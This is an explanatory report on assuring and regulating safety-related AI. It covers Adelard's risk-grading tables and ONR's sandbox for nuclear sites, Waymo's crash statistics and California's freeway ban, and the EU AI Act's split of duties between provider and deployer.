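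Independent checkers have to rely mostly on testing, because examining the numbers inside a trained model reveals little about what it will do. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundaries, such as temperatures just above and below an alarm's threshold, and assume that the program behaves predictably in between. They can't assume this of a vision model, which can fail on an unremarkable image that closely resembles one it handled correctly. A person often has to decide the right answer for each test image, so 46,000 tests would be expensive. Retraining the model to correct one error can also change its response to any other image, so the operator would have to test it again.

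Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, so the operator has to justify the whole system around the AI. The operator can argue that the AI's mistakes would do no harm, that other equipment or people would catch them, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it introduces, for instance by keeping workers away from radiation. Showing that mistakes are harmless isn't enough, because if every possible output is safe, a random number generator would be just as safe. The operator also has to show that the AI is better than the alternatives.

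### Two tables for grading risk

The second study, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), proposes two tables for deciding how much assurance an AI system needs. The tables are a consultancy's suggestions to ONR and concern AI in the equipment that controls and monitors a plant. The first table grades risk by autonomy.

| Level of autonomy | What the AI does | Relative risk |
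|---|---|---|
| Informative | Gives operators information, such as a summary of plant readings | Low |
| Advisory | Suggests an action, which a person must accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits, such as adjusting one valve, while an operator can intervene | Medium |
| Fully autonomous | Plans and carries out actions that affect several systems, with little oversight | High |

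These grades are relative, so advice could still be very dangerous if it misled control room staff during a critical operation. Adelard recommends developing and testing assurance methods for the first three levels before attempting full autonomy.

The second table combines the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with whether anyone would notice it. A failure is detectable if conventional equipment would easily pick it up or if it would be obvious to a person, probably at the time or soon afterwards. An undetectable failure may be a plausible but wrong answer that goes unnoticed until it affects other parts of the plant.

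| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

An operator can therefore lower the grade of a safety-related system by making the AI's failures visible, without improving the AI itself. But the table doesn't account for whether there is time to respond. If an AI system closes the wrong valve and the operator notices ten seconds later, the failure counts as detectable even if the damage took only five seconds. Adelard lists the ability to control and recover from a failure separately, among other factors that can raise or lower the risk.

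The tables build on a simpler grid in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published together in 2024. That grid sorts AI systems by their autonomy and the significance of their failure, and Adelard's main addition is whether the failure can be detected.

### Three systems in the tables

The following classification is an illustration, not Adelard's own. The first system predicts when pumps with no safety role will need servicing. The second decides which X-ray images of welds a human radiographer needs to see. The third visually identifies certain items of radioactive waste, and a conventional gamma-ray detector then checks them.

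| System | Grade for autonomy | Grade for effect and detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maintenance | Low: it advises the maintenance team | Low: no impact on safety functions |
| Weld inspection | Medium: most images it clears get no further check | Medium or high: a missed defect is hard to detect, and its effect depends on the weld |
| Waste sorting | Medium: it makes a simple decision within a fixed process | Low for items picked wrongly, medium for items missed, if the impact is minor |

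The grade for weld inspection depends more on how people work than on the software. If a radiographer looked at every image, the same AI would be advisory, and the radiographer could notice defects it had missed. But the AI would then save little of the radiographer's time.

One system may need more than one grade. The waste sorter's gamma detector, for example, would reveal that the AI had picked up the wrong item, but if it checks only the items the AI picked, it cannot reveal one that the AI overlooked.

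The two tables can also give different grades, as they might for a critical weld, and Adelard gives no rule for combining them. A cautious operator would use the higher grade. Even a low grade requires evidence. The operator of the pump software, for example, would have to show that the software cannot interfere with safety functions, and that frequent false alarms would not distract staff or strain other equipment.

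### Why the tables leave out failure frequency

Adelard's second table keeps two of the three scores that engineers multiply in FMECA, severity and detection, but drops occurrence. Adelard explains that the frequency of AI failures may be very hard to estimate, especially when they are caused by inputs unlike the training data. This frequency can also change whenever the developer retrains the model.

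Layer-of-protection analysis cannot avoid the problem in this way, because it needs a probability for every safeguard, such as the one in ten that Chambers assumed for his anomaly detector. Many AI models report a confidence value with each answer, but Adelard warns that there is little evidence of how these values relate to the chance that the answer is right, and that they should not be used in reliability calculations.

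Because the table leaves out frequency, a system that makes a dangerous mistake every week gets the same grade as one that makes it once in fifty years, if the effect and detectability are the same. An operator also cannot use the table to judge when it has added enough safeguards. ONR's principles include numerical targets, and nuclear sites use failure probabilities in their risk analyses, so an operator may still need a figure for the system as a whole.

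ONR's guide for computer systems offers a cautious way to choose one. It warns inspectors about operators that combine several modest safeguards to claim a very large reduction in risk, since one software fault might disable them all. For all the low-integrity computer systems in the same accident sequence combined, an operator should normally claim no better than about one failure in ten demands. Chambers's calculation assumes that the anomaly detector and the lidar system fail together once in 1,000 demands. Under ONR's limit, his estimate of one collision in a million years would become one in 10,000 years, ten times the rate his target allows. To claim a larger risk reduction, the operator would have to apply the two-part test to the systems.

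### Simple equipment that limits the AI

Since nobody can show that the AI itself is reliable enough, much of the safety argument depends on the equipment around it. Suppose an AI system adjusts a cooling-water valve to save energy, and engineers have shown that any opening between 40% and 60% is safe. A conventional limiter can stop the valve from moving outside that range, whatever the AI commands. The limiter does not need to calculate the best setting, so it can be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. This kind of fixed limit is called a guard.

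The argument is harder to make when the AI controls several things at once. Two valve positions may each be safe alone but dangerous together, so the engineers have to check every combination within the limits. Narrower limits are easier to justify, but they leave the AI less room to improve on a conventional controller.

Monitors watch for signs of trouble and trigger a response. Adelard distinguishes three kinds, each with its own weakness:

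- Environment monitors check whether the AI is working in the conditions it was designed for. A camera system might need good light, but deciding from an image whether the light is adequate can be difficult. It may be simpler to install extra lamps and a light sensor.
- Health monitors look for signs of uncertainty inside the AI. They usually depend on the AI's own calculations, so they may share its faults.
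- Behaviour monitors check the AI's outputs against limits known to be safe. They cannot tell whether an answer within those limits is correct.

A monitor also needs a safe response for when it detects a problem. Stopping may be safe for a waste-sorting robot but not for a cooling system. The alternative is often to hand control to a person, who has to understand the situation and act in time. In a passage that Adelard quotes, the three regulators warn that staff may second-guess everything an AI does, or trust it so completely that they stop checking. They suggest training, and alarms that indicate questionable performance.

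Some outputs can be checked before anyone uses them. If an AI proposes 100 designs for a component and conventional software can reliably test each one, 99 bad designs do little harm. An AI that fails most of the time could therefore be acceptable in design work, but not in a control system.

### Four stages of deployment

Adelard suggests that the industry start with simple, less critical uses and apply what it learns to harder ones. The first stage covers systems that pose minimal direct risk, such as tools that predict maintenance needs or highlight important alarms, and chatbots that help staff draft documents. Operators would still have to watch for indirect effects, including the gradual loss of skills.

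Systems in the second stage affect safety, but other equipment can limit them effectively. An AI system might adjust equipment within hard limits, or shut down a process when it detects a fault, with a conventional shutdown system as backup. Each false alarm would still interrupt operations.

In the third stage, monitors can't fully check the AI's behaviour, but the consequences of failure are low enough to tolerate, perhaps because the system can always return to a safe state. In Adelard's example, a simpler, more understandable model checks a complex neural network's decisions and can veto them. As with the factory vehicle's anomaly detector, the operator would have to check how independent the veto was of the network.

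The fourth stage covers AI whose failure could seriously affect safety. An operator would have to show that using it kept risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and might have to choose a less capable model that people can understand. Adelard expects some safety-critical uses to remain unjustifiable. An operator that has to restrict the AI too tightly may as well install conventional equipment.

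The four stages set an order for deployment, but Adelard wants research on all four at the same time. Its longer research plan allows three to ten years for the more complex systems. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first phase, which is to find the gaps.

### The sandbox of 2025–26

ONR and the Environment Agency ran their first AI sandbox in 2023 and a more detailed one between September 2025 and March 2026. A government fund for regulators' AI projects paid for it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the results.

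HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator also took part. The companies that might deploy AI were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the testing company TÜV SÜD were also partners.

For each use, the participants held online workshops and then a full day of in-person discussion. They drafted part of a mock safety case around three claims: that the requirements for the system are clear enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them despite drift and updates. All the systems used computer vision and had learned, or would learn, from labelled examples, and none would keep learning after installation.

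The weld system would sort images by whether they show a defect, and a second AI component would decide which defects needed action. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a defect that needs action, demonstrated with 95% confidence. A test on 29 such defects would be enough if the AI found them all. An AI that meets the standard could still miss one in ten. If 20 welds on a site have serious defects, the AI misses two, and a radiographer rechecks 5% of the images it cleared, she has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two missed defects.

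Human radiographers miss defects too, so the AI is not necessarily worse. But an AI model may miss the same unusual type of defect every time, while two radiographers might not. The developers had also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the tests cannot show how often the AI would raise a false alarm over a sound weld.

The companies working on waste had two projects. In one, AI would analyse video of falling drops of radioactive sludge, estimate how runny the sludge was and advise staff how far to fill a storage container. The developers initially aimed for it to characterise at least two drops correctly in each set of three, but they had not yet created the training data. The other project was the waste sorter. Staff currently sort waste by hand and, according to ONR, put none in the wrong category. The AI detected about 80% of the items it was looking for, which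 was still far from the companies' goal of sorting waste faster without losing accuracy.

The potential savings explain the industry's interest. Estimates in the report range from about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new power station to more than £400 million for waste sorting across the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's sites. These are the industry's own rough figures for technology not yet in use.

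### What the participants learned

Many of the technical findings concern the operator's ability to judge what it buys. ONR expects an operator to be an "intelligent customer", able to understand how an AI product could fail and whether it suits the site. These skills are scarce in the nuclear industry. Suppliers may also withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property, but the operator remains legally accountable. The report therefore advises operators to agree with suppliers early on access to evidence and control over updates.

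Training data can be scarce because nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds for an AI system to learn from. Developers can use artificial images or data from other industries, but they have to show that these resemble the real welds. An AI system that works on one site needs a new assessment before another site uses it, although some lessons will carry over.

Operators also have to decide which kind of mistake they would rather accept. If the developers make the weld system more sensitive, it will miss fewer defects but send more good welds for unnecessary checks. The right balance depends on the consequences of a leak and on what other protection exists, and the operator knows both better than the supplier does.

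The advice on updates is less settled. ONR's report says that not every change requires a complete reassessment and calls for a proportionate way to decide. Adelard thinks any change to the training data or process will probably require one, because nobody can predict the effects. The two positions are compatible if only changes outside the model, such as replacing a computer screen, are exempt from a complete reassessment. Neither document gives operators a rule for cases in between, such as a new camera.

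The report recommends stricter controls when a system first enters service. For waste sorting, staff could measure how often the AI makes each kind of mistake and remove unnecessary checks as the evidence grows. The company would need to plan for this when it designs the facility. If safety would depend on staff doing the work when the AI is unavailable, they must also keep the skills to do it.

### How much reassurance an operator can take

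The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR cautions that this conclusion rests on limited information about two types of use, and that the report is not a formal regulatory position. If a company applies to use one of the systems, a separate team will assess it. Whether the system meets the safety requirements will depend on the detailed design and the evidence.

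The project did not compare Britain's goal-setting law with rule-based law, and no system went through a real approval, so ONR goes too far when it says the project confirmed the advantage of goal-setting law for new technology. There is better evidence that the discussions were useful. The companies reported less uncertainty about their projects, and the regulators reported learning more about AI. These are the participants' own opinions, and the seven-month timetable limited the number of topics they could examine.

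The exercise also couldn't supply the established good practice that ALARP arguments normally rely on. ONR acknowledges that such practice is still emerging and has not yet been validated through extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. Few nuclear installations anywhere use AI in operations, particularly for safety-related functions. For now, the report points operators to guidance from several bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and to the three regulators' joint paper.

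Building up that practice through sandboxes takes a lot of time from both regulators and companies. ONR has funded them by competing for government grants, which may not arrive when a company needs help. It is considering industry funding, company-run sandboxes, and a shorter service to check early designs for fundamental flaws. ONR and the Environment Agency have also contributed to an international exercise on AI organised by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which could spread the work among more countries. ONR planned to finish a handbook for future sandboxes by the end of 2026 and to review the companies' progress with them in early 2027.

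## Driverless cars: a safety case followed by monitoring on the road

Before running driverless cars, a company usually has to argue that its system is safe, as a nuclear operator does. But public roads are far less controlled than a nuclear site, and some faults appear only after millions of miles, so regulators also need to monitor the cars in service. The best-documented case is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, which carries passengers without a driver in 15 American cities. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

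### Who the deployer is

Waymo develops the driving software, fits it to cars that other firms build, and runs the taxi service. Because it is both provider and deployer, it has the training data and test results as well as the records of every trip, so it does not face the factory manager's main problem. Regulators, police and other road users are the ones who lack information.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) places the legal duties on the "manufacturer", a term that includes a firm installing self-driving technology in someone else's vehicle. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also regulates Waymo, as a passenger carrier. The DMV's new rules leave the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In November 2025, the DMV approved Waymo's plan to serve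 more of the state (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). Waymo then filed an updated passenger safety plan, which the CPUC approved in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Where nobody on board is expected to take over, a licensed operator is responsible for running the journeys. One company can be both, but a bus firm that bought driverless shuttles could be the operator without having written any of the software. When a private car drives itself for part of a journey, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives during that part.

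California also bars manufacturers from letting a customer's car drive itself until the car has the latest validated safety and map updates.

### Three sets of rules

The British Act leaves much of the detail to regulations and a statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the industry group ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

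A UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They take effect in January 2027. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including Britain and EU members, can use them to approve a type of vehicle for sale. National law still determines who may run a taxi service and who is liable.

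Of the three regimes, only California's already governs a large driverless fleet. The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, replacing a version from 2018.

| | Great Britain | UN regulation | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Act passed in 2024; principles in draft in September 2026 | Adopted in June 2026; takes effect in January 2027 | Adopted in April 2026, with some duties starting in July |
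| Safety case | Left to regulations | Required | Required, as a detailed description |
| Safety management system | Left to regulations | Required and audited | Described within the safety case |
| Monitoring in service | Ministers must monitor performance and can demand information | Manufacturers must monitor vehicles and report | Reports of crashes, stranded cars and miles driven; police notices |
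| Yardstick | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | No unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk |

A safety management system is the set of arrangements a company uses to find, control and review its risks. It shows whether the company is likely to notice when the safety case for an individual product stops being true.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant to have a safety case that covers equipment failures, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, the AI, cybersecurity, and daily operations. The applicant gives the DMV a "comprehensive description" of the case and the evidence, which may be less than the full case, and the DMV can consult outside experts. The applicant must also certify that, based on its own tests, it is satisfied that the cars are safe, and must sign its reports under penalty of perjury.

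A company applying for a permit for ordinary cars must also complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that already has a permit needs 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case before it can add a new type of road.

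### A human driver as the yardstick

The British Act's safety principles are meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

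It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics cover all drivers and nobody counts the careful ones separately. The phrase resembles the test British courts use for careless and dangerous driving, which concerns how someone drove on one occasion and does not depend on a crash rate. The draft principles likewise describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users.

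A fleet with a low crash rate can still fail a standard of behaviour. It might hurt far fewer people than careful drivers do but make mistakes that no careful driver would make. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a good average safety record is not enough if the cars drive negligently in particular situations or shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians.

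"No unreasonable risk" does not compare cars with human drivers, but it gives companies no figure to aim for, and the DMV decides case by case what is unreasonable. None of the three yardsticks is quite equivalent to ALARP, which can require further controls on a system that is already safer than the alternative. A company that has shown its cars to be safer than careful drivers has met the human yardstick, even if another sensor would prevent more injuries at little cost.

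### What UL 4600 adds

A company can write a well-organised safety case and still forget a hazard. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, which is meant to prevent such omissions. It contains long lists of topics that a safety case must address, including the roads and weather the vehicle will meet, vulnerable road users, sensors, machine learning, maintenance and misuse.

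The lists work like the guide words in a HAZOP study but are much more specific. Some items are compulsory, and the company can leave out others if it explains why they do not apply or why it has chosen a different approach. An assessor who did not write the case then checks whether the case covers the items properly. This partly answers Leveson's concern about confirmation bias, because people who expect to find the vehicle safe still have to consider hazards somebody else chose.

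UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to particular claims in the safety case, but it does not prescribe particular tests or set an acceptable crash rate. For example, if the case includes the claim that a car will enter a closed lane no more than once in 10,000 encounters with roadworks, the company has to count the entries. If the rate is higher, the claim is false and the case needs revising, even if nobody was hurt.

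California's rules require companies to follow relevant standards and best practices, and they share several ideas with UL 4600. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), in a January draft, listed 14 elements for the safety case, from remote assistance to misuse by passengers, and linked them to performance indicators. Even if a list makes a company write about roadworks, the company may not anticipate every way a crew might lay out its cones.

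### What test miles can prove

The amount that testing can prove depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is approximately

e^(−rn)

As with statistical tests of nuclear software, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a failure the limit is about

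3 / n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the cars really were safer than people.

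California's requirement of 50,000 miles is far lower than this. If a car drove that distance without a particular type of failure, the upper limit on its rate of that failure would be one in about 16,700 miles. For fatal crashes, that is 5,500 times the human rate. The requirement can identify a car that routinely drives badly, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of deaths.

The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later. Ten million miles in dry Phoenix provide little evidence about driving in snow in Denver. Simulation lets companies test rare situations much more often, but it covers only the situations somebody has thought to simulate, and the tests are only as accurate as the simulator.

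### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless mileage is now about equal to Kalra and Paddock's figure. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

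The mileage does not prove that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation holds only if there were no deaths, whoever was at fault, because the national rate also counts every death. The California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), mentions two deaths in crashes that companies had reported to the federal road safety agency since 2021. If both involved Waymo's cars, the upper limit on its fleet's death rate would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate in the RAND study. The true rate could be much lower, but the fleet has driven too few miles to tell.

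Injury crashes are frequent enough to give a firmer answer. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse. A difference as large as 82% over 270 million miles is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and it matters more whether the comparison is fair.

In their published method, Waymo's researchers compare the crashes the company must report to the federal agency with police records of crashes involving human-driven cars in the same areas. They divide the human crashes by estimates of how far people drove. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and add an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Both sets include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

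Critics question several of these choices. The allowance for unreported crashes is an estimate. By one common figure, about a third of injury crashes never reach police records. If the 82% reduction depends on that allowance, removing it would lower the reduction to about 74%. The human group also includes drunk drivers and old cars. If careful drivers in modern cars had half as many injury crashes as the comparison group (an invented figure), Waymo would have 64% fewer than those drivers. With both changes, Waymo would still have about 47% fewer injury crashes, so the conclusion that its cars hurt fewer people holds under fairly harsh assumptions.

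The average also combines results from many versions of the software, and good results on city streets can hide poor ones elsewhere. Earlier versions of Waymo's comparison covered only surface streets, because the company did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025. A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts no one. Such driving led to the freeway restriction.

### How California barred Waymo from freeways

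Waymo's cars drove into active freeway construction zones on 18 May 2026. The company paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Its recall report in June described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year, after corrective actions and restrictions.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past, and a video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

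The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order covers the permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, making driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". In the draft definition from January, an imminent hazard means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the regulator can finish investigating.

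Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It nevertheless stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on city streets.

The DMV could not have imposed such a limited restriction a year earlier. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when cars run by Cruise, a rival company, blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The April rules let it limit the number of cars, the hours, the area or the type of road. If the DMV can bar a company from freeways without shutting down its whole service, it has less reason to wait until someone is hurt before it acts.

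### How the regulator could have found out

It is unclear from news reports how the DMV first learned of the two November incidents, but its reporting rules leave few possibilities. Companies must report crashes, but neither incident appears to have involved one. They report stranded cars only quarterly, and only if a car could not continue by itself. Hard-braking reports are required for test permits and new applications, but not for routine service. A car that drives into a coned-off lane and out again therefore need not appear in any regular report.

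The DMV can also learn about incidents from police. Since July, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to the company's representative. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent, so the DMV may depend on the company to forward it. The notice carries no fine, and according to the State Assembly's briefing, it is unclear what the DMV will do with one.

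The DMV may also act on credible reports from other agencies, the public or online platforms. The highway patrol saw the Interstate 280 incident, and the video spread widely before the order became public. Such sources are useful but haphazard. The State Assembly's briefing says the DMV previously learned of stranded cars only through social media and the news. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes.

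Once the DMV learns of one incident, it can demand a list of similar ones, with video and software versions. This works only if the company answers honestly. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits, partly over claims that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the dragging. Under the British Act, giving false or misleading safety information can be a crime, and government inspectors will be able to investigate incidents without having to decide who was to blame.

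### What the assessment before launch had missed

Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it expands, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It began carrying its own employees on freeways in Phoenix in early 2024, well before it opened freeway rides to the public. These tests did not prevent the errors at closed work zones.

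If a car met a confusing freeway closure once every 50,000 miles on average (an invented figure), a company that drove the 25,000 test miles now required for a new type of road would have about a 60% chance of meeting none. A fleet that drove a million freeway miles a week would meet about 20 every week.

A fleet can also repeat an error in a way that human drivers seldom do. Three of Waymo's cars entered the same closure, presumably because they ran similar software and interpreted the scene in the same way. This is a common-cause failure, and it becomes more dangerous as more cars run the same software.

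Continued monitoring was also needed to check the repair. After the recall in June, Waymo had reason to think it had dealt with the problem, but the November closure showed that it had not done so completely.

The episode does not show whether California's new safety case would have caught the fault. The DMV had approved Waymo's operations before April 2026, and permits remain valid until the DMV suspends or revokes them or the company gives them up. Waymo therefore seems to have needed a safety case under the new rules only when it next applied for a significant change.

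To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It can still test there with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has given no timetable and not published a figure for "reliably". If it wanted 95% confidence that the cars mishandle no more than one closure in 1,000, they would have to pass about 3,000 varied closures without an error. If the cars met one confusing closure every 50,000 miles, that would take 150 million miles of ordinary driving, so Waymo will probably have to seek out roadworks, stage them on test tracks and rely heavily on simulation.

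## The EU AI Act: duties divided between provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, divides the duties for "high-risk" systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. These are usually separate firms, but Waymo both builds its driving software and runs the taxis, so regulators can hold it to every duty. The Act takes the same approach as EU law on products such as lifts and toys. As Data Protection Report explains, the provider has to assess the system, declare that it meets the listed requirements and attach a CE mark before selling it. The deployer then has to use the system properly.

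The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety check. While the delay was still a proposal, the Council of the EU explained that no system would legally count as high-risk until the classification rules applied.

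### Which water systems count as high-risk

Suppose a water company buys an AI system from the outside supplier that developed it. The system reads pressure sensors across the company's drinking-water network and slows pumps or closes valves when it detects a dangerous change. Too much pressure can burst a main, and too little can let dirty groundwater in through cracks. The company runs the system from a control room with one operator on duty at night.

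The list of sensitive uses includes "safety components" in the supply of water. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, with examples of systems that do and do not count as high-risk. One example, on the Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure*, is AI that acts as a pressure sensor in a water pressure monitoring system, so the company's system would probably qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

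According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Act covers an infrastructure system only if its operator has been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A small utility without that status could run the same software with none of the high-risk duties. A designated operator does not have to tell suppliers its status and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its tender documents.

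The draft guidelines classify systems more by their function than by the possible effects of their failure. AI that runs the same pumps to save electricity would probably count as optimisation and so fall outside the high-risk category, although a bad command could lower the pressure just as far. In one electricity example, the European Commission accepts that wrong forecasts could affect grid stability but excludes the system because the link to harm is indirect. Adelard's tables for nuclear sites would grade such a system by the effect of its failure.

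Some of the draft's examples are hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. The operator's check should not explain the difference, because the draft also states that human involvement "has no effect" on classification. A grid company whose system falls between the two examples would have to guess whether it is high-risk.

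### The provider's risk management and instructions

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The water company's supplier has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then has to adopt controls and test the system against thresholds it set in advance. For example, a sensor might freeze at its last reading, so the AI receives steady pressure readings while a main is bursting. The supplier could program the system to treat any reading that has not changed for ten minutes as unreliable.

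The provider must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and the residual risk must be "acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable" by a number or a test like ALARP's gross disproportion test. In practice the provider judges this first, and a regulator may later disagree.

Under Article 13, the supplier has to give the company instructions that cover:

- the system's purpose and its tested accuracy
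- known circumstances that could create a risk
- the input data it needs
- maintenance, including software updates
- the measures for human oversight

These would answer several of the questions that the factory manager could not answer about her pallet vehicle. The company would still not receive the full technical documentation, which the supplier keeps for the authorities, and the instructions might give an average accuracy without the worst test results.

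Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider can build some of these measures into the product and leave others to the deployer, as manufacturers of hospital software do with hospitals. For instance, it might build a stop button and instruct the deployer to have an operator confirm any valve closure that would cut off more than 1,000 homes.

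For infrastructure systems, the provider can check its own compliance without an outside body, so the deployer receives a declaration of compliance from a firm that wants to sell to it. Offshore and nuclear operators, by contrast, have to satisfy a regulator before they start.

### The water company's duties under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the legal text that sets out the deployer's main duties. A company that breaches them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

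| Duty | What the water company might do |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Use the system only on the kinds of pump and pipe that the supplier specified |
| Assign competent oversight | Train the night operator and give her authority to override the system |
| Provide suitable input data, where it controls them | Place sensors in old and hilly districts as well as on the newest mains |
| Monitor the system | Compare its alarms with actual bursts and customers' complaints |
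| Suspend use if following the instructions may still create a serious risk | Switch to manual control and tell the supplier and the authority |
| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Store the sensor readings and the commands to valves |
| Report serious incidents | Tell the supplier immediately, then the authority |

Water use changes with the seasons, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could not compare this summer's performance with last summer's, and could miss slow drift. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for this system is arguably two years or more. To meet the duty to suspend safely, the company also needs to be able to run the network without the AI. If its operators have not run the network by hand for three years, turning the system off may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

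Water companies already have to report disruptions within 24 hours under the directive on critical entities. To avoid duplication, the Commission's draft guidance on incidents requires an extra report under the AI Act only for violations of fundamental rights, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. This saves paperwork in an emergency, but it could also mean that the authority responsible for AI products does not hear about a burst main, even if other utilities use the same software.

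Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider without meaning to, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the water company bought the electricity-saving software and then used it to trigger emergency shut-offs, it would take on a provider's duties for a product it did not design. The rule stops firms from repurposing software casually. It may also discourage useful changes, such as retraining the system on data from the company's own pipes, because the company cannot easily tell which changes are "substantial".

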